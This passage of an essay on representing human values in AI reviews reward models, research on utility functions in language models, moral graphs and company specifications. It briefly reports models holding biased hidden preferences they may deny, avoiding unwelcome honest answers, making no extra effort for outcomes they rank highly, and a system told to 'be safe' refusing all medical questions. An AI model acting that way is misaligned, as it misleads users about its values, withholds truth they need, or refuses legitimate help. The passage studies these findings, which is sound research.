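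*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies people's preferences, we can't distinguish respecting their agency from shaping what they want. Suppose months of soothing answers have taught Victor to prefer reassurance to facts, so he himself rates the vague response about his fever higher. The assistant has served him well by that standard, but anyone who respects him has reason to object to how it shaped his preference.

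Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) also extends the criticism, using the example of a hospital where nurses may emphasize speaking up for patients more, and physicians accurate diagnosis. If developers pool the two groups' ratings, this difference may disappear. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites Anderson's paper on Sen, extends the criticism too, calling for "thick models of value".

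### What a single score can capture

Defenders of reward models can point out that a single number can depend on many things, as a diving judge's score depends on the takeoff, the somersaults and the entry. A reward model takes the whole exchange as input and is usually built from a large language model. It could give a lower score to a response that tells Victor the facts in a sneering tone. It could also respond to signs of motive, such as a warning that seems to be there only to protect the hospital. One comparison doesn't reveal why Amira chose as she did, but thousands of varied comparisons may. If most raters favor candor even when it invites a lawsuit, a reward model that tracks only legal caution will predict their choices badly.

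Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a similar reply, that helpfulness, beauty and other values are features that the reward combines. They object that such values aren't simple features. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires knowing what others in the field have already found, and judging whether someone helped requires working out what the person being helped was trying to do. This objection is good against a short checklist but weaker against a reward model built from a language model, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words.

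In *Learning When Not to Measure*, Rathje (2024) hypothesizes, but does not show experimentally, that a language model may treat the same description as more like a person or more like a resource, depending on the prompt. If this is correct, a model might distinguish respect from use in one conversation and confuse them in the next.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' better objection is that even a sensitive score leaves out the reasons for a trade-off. Suppose one response about Victor's fever is candid but cold, another is warm but evasive, and both score 1.5. The training signal favors neither, and doesn't show that the first needs warmth and the second needs candor. Such scores are crude feedback but still useful, just as a diver whose judges never explain their marks can learn a good deal from her scores over several hundred dives.

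A different limitation concerns time. When an AI system acts in a series of steps, engineers often add up a reward for each step:

total reward = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the situation at a given step, and a is what the system does. Suppose that on Monday an assistant promises Omar not to order groceries without asking him, and on Friday the fridge is empty. If the description of Friday's situation includes the fridge but not the promise, ordering groceries gets the same reward as it would without the promise.

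The remedy is to include the promise in the description of the present state, which must contain everything relevant from the past. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Abel and colleagues (2021) and Bowling and colleagues (2023) for formal statements of this requirement. Alternatively, engineers can score the whole history at once. A reward model that scores an entire conversation already does this for promises made earlier in it. So a numerical score can take account of promises if they have been recorded.

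But scoring whole histories makes it harder to learn the right scores from what people do. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more than oranges, or she may assign a value of 1 to buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges, and 0 to everything else. Both hypotheses fit her purchases, just as two opposite hypotheses fitted Dana's choices. Nina's careers also remain a problem, because giving each history a score still ranks every history against every other.

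### Utility functions in language models

A reward model is a tool for training, and its scores need not match any preferences the trained language model has. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the scores with such preferences, and they tested language models directly. They took 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They then fitted utility functions to the choices and found that the fit was better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

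Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. The choices made by OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and that controlling these value systems will take more than training models to give acceptable answers.

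Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote 100 sets of seven outcomes, each ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every outcome with 30 fixed alternatives. On average, only 59.5 percent of the resulting preference curves rose or stayed level from the least desirable outcome to the most desirable. Larger models were not generally more consistent, and GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, did better than the full GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 models were much more consistent when they could reason before answering.

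The test is strict, since a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, and most curves rose overall. But the dips don't seem to come from an inability to distinguish better versions from worse ones. When the models compared two versions from the same set directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. A model could pick the better of two outcomes in a direct comparison, yet choose it less often than the worse one when each was paired with the same alternative.

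Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, did find that consistency increases with capability. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they picked. This is compatible with the other result, because a model can have few cycles among different tasks and still show dips when one outcome improves by small steps. Wang and colleagues also measured capability with a general index, while Ajayi and colleagues mainly compared models of different sizes.

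Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, a preference that would matter to Victor. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the estimated effect means that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. The researchers doubt that training objectives explain all the preferences they observed. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, yet the models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task.

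Smart and colleagues question whether it is surprising that utility theory describes models whose developers trained them according to its axioms. One comparison in Ajayi and colleagues' results gives some support to the idea that training produces this fit. The language model GLM-4.5 passed their test on only 10 percent of curves after training only to predict text, while the finished assistant passed on almost 80 percent. However, the researchers inferred the unfinished model's choices from the probabilities it gave to words, which may explain some of the difference, and the later training involved more than human preferences.

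Consistency also matters when a language model estimates what somebody else wants. A travel agent program might ask a model how much a customer would pay for a hotel with a pool, and use the answers to choose for her. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels and found that no single utility function could reproduce a model's judgments. So even in shopping and travel, where people are most willing to trade off their values, a program may be maximizing numbers that do not represent any coherent set of preferences.

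Amira and Paul could both pass every test of consistency, and the results still wouldn't show why they rank things as they do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function of the kind economists use to measure welfare. A model's later behavior is better evidence than its stated preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

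In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the A-or-B method with seven models and found utility functions that predicted 94 percent of the choices they had held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for an imaginary competition. If a text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges, who did not know which outcome was at stake, preferred the texts written for high-ranked outcomes 51 percent of the time, no better than chance.

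The models could have written better essays. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time. The models also sometimes responded to the stakes, writing somewhat worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. They may not have treated the imaginary prize as real, and plenty of people would write the same essay whatever the sponsor promised. But ranking an outcome highly without making more effort for it is not valuing it in Anderson's sense.

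## Other ways to represent values in AI systems

Amira wanted the hospital's assistant to tell Victor about the wrong antibiotic because she respected him. To capture this, a record would have to show that she valued Victor, not just an accurate answer, and how she valued him. It would also have to show which conduct counts as respectful in a hospital, and what to do when respect conflicts with something else, such as letting a feverish man sleep. Her choice between two responses shows none of this. Researchers have proposed formats that record more, and AI companies write long documents about how they want their models to behave.

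### Several scores instead of one

The smallest change is to give each response several scores, which engineers call a *vector-valued reward*. Suppose raters score three answers to Victor's question about his fever from 0 to 10:

| Response | Candor | Kindness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candid but cold** | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| **Warm but evasive** | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| **Candid and fairly kind** | 8 | 6 | 14 |

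Unlike the sum, the separate scores show what each of the first two responses lacks.

The assistant still has to choose, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two ways of settling conflicts between scores. Under a *priority* rule, one score always comes first and the others only break ties. If candor comes first, the cold response wins, because 9 is higher than 8 and the large difference in kindness doesn't count. Under a *constraint*, one score only has to stay within a certain range while the system maximizes another. For example:

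maximize kindness, provided that candor ≥ 7

The third response now ranks first. This is a better result, but it depends on the 7, which someone had to choose. If engineers add a second constraint, such as protecting the nurse's privacy, there may be no response that satisfies both, and the formula doesn't specify which one to relax.

Suppose that by deceiving Victor, the assistant could somehow stop two other systems from deceiving their patients, which is Abe's problem again. Unlike a total, a constraint on the assistant's *own* deceptions can forbid the lie however many others it would prevent, without the infinite weights that caused trouble for Dreier. But engineers can just as easily write a constraint on deceptions by anyone, so they must already know which constraint respect for Victor requires. The scores also don't record why candor matters, since Paul could mark candor as accurately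 as Amira does while caring only about lawsuits.

Vectors are more helpful with hard choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Separate scores for freedom and security would show that neither option is better on both, and the system could leave the choice to the person who has to live with it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend considering utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers, and networks of preferences that depend on circumstances, as when someone wants frankness from a doctor but tact from a dinner guest. They warn that any format has to be compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible histories of the world would be enormous and offer little guidance in a new situation.

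### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a model of how people get from their values to their decisions. It has three stages, which Nina's choice of career can illustrate:

1. **Evaluate.** Separate procedures assess the careers, one for each evaluative concept she uses, such as musical interest or financial security.
2. **Commensurate.** Another procedure combines these assessments as far as it can. It ranks the orchestra job with the raise above the same job without it, and leaves the law job unranked against both. It may also record why she made a particular trade-off.
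3. **Decide.** She chooses in light of this incomplete ranking, by taking either the better-paid orchestra job or the law job.

The second stage depends on context, so the model can describe a woman who trades time for money when she books a holiday but not when her mother is dying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think people go through all three stages every time. A nurse who has often told patients about mistakes may do it from habit, but we can still explain what she does by her values.

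The model describes people and is not a design for an AI system, but a system could in principle use it in reverse to infer which concepts people were applying from their decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone provide enough information, so they suggest taking the approximate meanings of evaluative words from language models and building them into the first stage. This is a research agenda, and the model's success will depend on how well someone can specify the procedures.

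The model can accommodate much of Anderson's theory. Leah could use one of her evaluation procedures to judge whether going to the wedding would adequately express her love for her mother, and the second stage would then compare acts without ranking her mother against her friend. The order of the stages is harder to reconcile with how people judged Robert, the hospital director. Suppose he works out how much money the hospital would save by letting Johnny die and then, at the second stage, gives the savings no weight. He reaches the right decision, but Tetlock's participants thought less of him if he had deliberated for long. Some expressive norms limit what a person may consider at all, so the model would need a filter before the first stage.

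### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people directly about their values. They define a value as a set of criteria someone attends to when making a certain kind of choice, and they exclude criteria that are merely instrumental. A woman choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion counts, because it connects the choice to something she wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish".

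They record each value on a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", ChatGPT should spark genuine curiosity in the user and pay attention to moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of real curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user toward a passion. Listing what to pay attention to is close to Anderson's idea that valuing shapes what we notice, as when the father wakes at his daughter's cough. But this card plainly describes a human value, since a chatbot exchanging text can't see a user's eyes light up. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person may not be the best for a language model in the same situation.

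The cards are the points of a *moral graph*. Each arrow in the graph has three parts:

(context, value A, value B)

An arrow from A to B means that participants consider B wiser than A in this context. B is wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs A, because B makes clear what was important about A or balances it with other concerns. For questions about motivating a child, an arrow runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", since both aim at a sense of achievement and participants thought curiosity was the better way to it. No arrow connects curiosity with fostering a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other would change the subject rather than make someone wiser.

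Klingefjord and colleagues built a graph with 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and 97 percent of them arrived at a card. GPT-4 then wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. An arrow between the two values went into the graph if a majority said yes. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

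To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores higher if people judge it wiser than values that themselves score high. Suppose people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and encouragement wiser than curiosity. With PageRank's usual setting, each value starts with the same amount and passes on 85 percent of its score:

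discipline = 1

curiosity = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

encouragement = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57

Curiosity and encouragement have each won one comparison, but encouragement comes out ahead because it beat a stronger rival.

Most participants (89.1 percent) felt well represented by the process. After seeing their own value beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89 percent thought its position was fair. About three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process also scored better on such questions than two deliberations, each with 300 people, in which participants voted on one another's written comments.

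Some evidence suggests that the graph can identify expertise. "Informed Autonomy", the value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion, rose to the top of the graph's ranking as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. This result is encouraging but covers only one value and one question.

Participants endorsed cards written for their own question 38.2 percent of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3 percent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards are so general that they fit both advice about an abortion and advice about homework.

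The interviews also lost some of what people said. A language model rated the participants' opening answers for ideology and gave the highest score to a woman who had written that the girl "would be committing murder". GPT-4 later summed up her value as "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted this only for Christians, because she thought that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her own faith. The published card omits her condition. GPT-4 also assured her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to combine many people's values into one target for training. GPT-4 wrote the stories too, so it may have influenced which values people considered wiser, a bias that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge.

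The graph doesn't record modes of valuing, although the phrase "uphold, honor, or cherish" suggests that it does. The phrase serves only to decide which criteria to keep. The cards list those criteria without showing whether the person honors the thing or cherishes it. The interviewer discards criteria that are merely instrumental, so the graph leaves out use altogether and can't show that someone is using what she ought to respect.

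Klingefjord and colleagues settle conflicts by checking whether people are talking about different contexts, or whether a third value balances the first two. They left a conflict unresolved about 4 percent of the time. The graph contained one small cycle, and they ignored its arrows. Where one side can win only if the other loses, they suggest voting or separate models for different users. Such conflicts may be more common outside their sample. They may also be more common in a dispute about what a model did to somebody than in a 15-minute exercise about what it should consider.

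All these ratings concern the process and the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues did not yet know whether people would prefer a model trained on the graph.

### Thick models of value

Some of the same researchers have since made the moral graph part of a larger program. *Full-Stack Alignment* draws on Anderson's 1993 book as well as her paper on Sen. Its "thick models" are a family of methods without a common data structure. Each method restricts what can count as a value or a norm, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without determining what people write. For example, a criterion might count as a value only if attending to it is part of living well, as in the moral graph, and a rule might count as a norm only if a community practices it. Other methods would test whether people could justify a principle to one another, or whether it improves on the principle it replaces.

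Suppose a user tells an assistant that she wants to live more healthily. An assistant that treats this as a target might optimize her cholesterol and expected lifespan. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, the better assistant finds out what she cares about, which may be vitality and the joy of moving around. It records those as what she values and treats her cholesterol as important because of them.

The program comes closer than the other proposals to Anderson's expressive norms. When people applaud a performance or bow in greeting, they understand that this is how one shows appreciation or respect. A preference model can represent only that they enjoy bowing or expect to gain something by it. As one remedy, *Full-Stack Alignment* recommends having an AI system watch a group and attribute to norms whatever collective behavior it can't explain by individual desires. In a courtroom, such a system could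 infer a norm of standing when the judge comes in, since nobody gains anything by getting up. But people might stand out of fear or superstition, so the system would need to learn more before it could conclude that standing *honors* the judge.

What an act expresses matters when a rule is applied to a case its writers did not have in mind. For example, members of a minority sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves as a mark of identity. An AI moderator that applies only the rule against the word will ban them. A moderator using a thick model would also consider what the word expresses between these speakers, and whether the people the rule protects could accept its enforcement here. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes how a moderator might reason this way, but it lists "still mostly theoretical" and the small number of implementations among the problems of thick models. The moral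 graph is the most developed example so far, and it does not record what acts express.

### Constitutions and specifications

The simplest alternative is to write the values down in ordinary language. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that unstructured text is too indefinite to reason from. Suppose a company tells its system to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the concepts would do a little of both. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the system may start refusing all medical questions, which nobody could have predicted from the two instructions.

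This is a fair criticism of a one-line instruction, but a company can write a longer one that explains that helping a student means helping her learn, and why. Thick models also rely on text. A values card is a list of phrases, a context in the moral graph is a phrase such as "When advising someone in distress", and a language model has to interpret both. Philosophers have always used ordinary prose to distinguish respecting people from using them, and a model that has read a lot of prose may well be able to follow the distinction.

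Klingefjord and colleagues concede that even a vague word like "wise" might work as an instruction if the model already knows which values suit which context. But they worry that nobody could then find out which values the model was applying, or make sure they were the best values rather than the average ones. That is a good reason to want records people can inspect, and a long document with worked examples is easier to inspect than a reward model.

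Anthropic has written such a document for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior and lists several Claude models among the contributors. In the preface to the current online version, Anthropic makes the document the final authority on its vision for Claude and explains that it is written mainly for Claude. Anthropic also uses words normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because Claude learned from human text and will probably reason with human concepts.

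Virtue words describe ways of acting better than they describe outcomes. We say a doctor is patient because of how she treats the people in front of her, not because she has increased the amount of patience in the world. She wouldn't be showing patience if she snapped at Victor as a warning to two impatient colleagues. Respect and care, as Anderson understands them, therefore fit naturally in a document about character, though a developer could still use the document to promote good results.

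OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The reorganized Spec rests on five values, which are care, human agency, honesty (paired with transparency), the minimization of harm, and being faithful to what people intend.

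The entry on care is the closest to a mode of valuing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following the relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. This specifies whom a model should be concerned about and what it should notice, and leaves the rest to existing norms. The entries on care and honesty both describe ways of acting. Honesty means that the model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Harm minimization is mixed because it combines firm boundaries with attention to foreseeable consequences.

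Human agency sounds more like an outcome to promote, because OpenAI describes it as *strengthening* people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Suppose Omar asks for a letter of complaint to his landlord. An assistant trying to strengthen his abilities might make him draft it himself. One that respected his agency would write the letter, and show him how to write the next one if he wanted to learn. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, mentions helping users to make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, which fits the second assistant better. Both readings will usually lead to the same behavior, but where they differ, the first could justify a good deal of condescension.

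The Spec resolves conflicts between instructions with a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. But the chain of command can't settle how blunt to be with Victor if nobody has said, so the model has to rely on its reading of the context and on the Spec's examples.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Spec with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The question about Victor's operation is one such example, because respect and legal caution favored the same response.

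The reasons in even a well-written document may be lost in training. In *constitutional AI*, a language model uses a list of principles to compare responses, and engineers then train a model on the comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest something similar for the moral graph, with people or a language model rating how well each response fits the winning card. In both cases, the reasons influence the ratings but aren't recorded in them.

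The formats differ in how much they record before training starts:

| | What is valued | In which mode | Norms of expression | How conflicts are settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vector-valued rewards** | Whatever engineers choose to score | Not recorded | Only if engineers build them into a score or constraint | Priorities or constraints; some options may stay unranked |
| **Evaluate, commensurate, decide** | Whatever the person's concepts pick out | Possible, if a concept describes it | Possible, if a concept describes them | A ranking that depends on context and may have gaps |
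| **Moral graph** | What people attend to for its own sake | Not distinguished | Contexts, but not what acts express | Judgments about which value is wiser |
| **Thick models** | Depends on the method | Possible | Yes, in methods based on social practices | Reasons people could accept, or a better value |
| **OpenAI's Model Spec** | People's aims and circumstances, among other things | In prose, for instance as care | By reference to social and professional norms | Chain of command, examples and judgment |

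### Representing respect and having it

An AI system could perfectly represent how people value things without valuing any of them in Anderson's sense. Similarly, a con artist may know exactly what a loyal friend would notice, feel and do, and use that knowledge to get people's savings.

Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that writing values down doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, and that it was exploring new training methods to help models internalize the principles.

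Researchers can look for some signs of valuing without settling whether a system feels anything. Paul's choice about the fever depended on the risk of a lawsuit, and a researcher could check whether an assistant's answer does too. She could tell it in some trials that candor saves the hospital money and in others that candor costs the hospital money. If the assistant respects patients, this shouldn't affect what it tells Victor. She could also put a mistake in his records and ask about something else, to see whether the assistant notices the mistake and mentions it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a test of this general kind and found that models made no extra effort for the outcomes they ranked highly. Passing such tests would be evidence that a system responds to the right reasons, but not that it has emotions, which Anderson also counts as part of valuing.

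Victor may not mind. He needs the assistant to tell him the truth about the antibiotic with some tact, and a system that only represents respect could do that. Other people could even use it to show him respect. If the hospital's staff have agreed that patients are entitled to hear about mistakes, and have set up the assistant to tell them, they have made the kind of joint commitment that Anderson and Pildes require of a group. The assistant's message can then express the hospital's respect for Victor, just as a letter typed by an indifferent clerk could. If they set it up that way only because the lawyers had found candor cheaper, even the same words would express something else.
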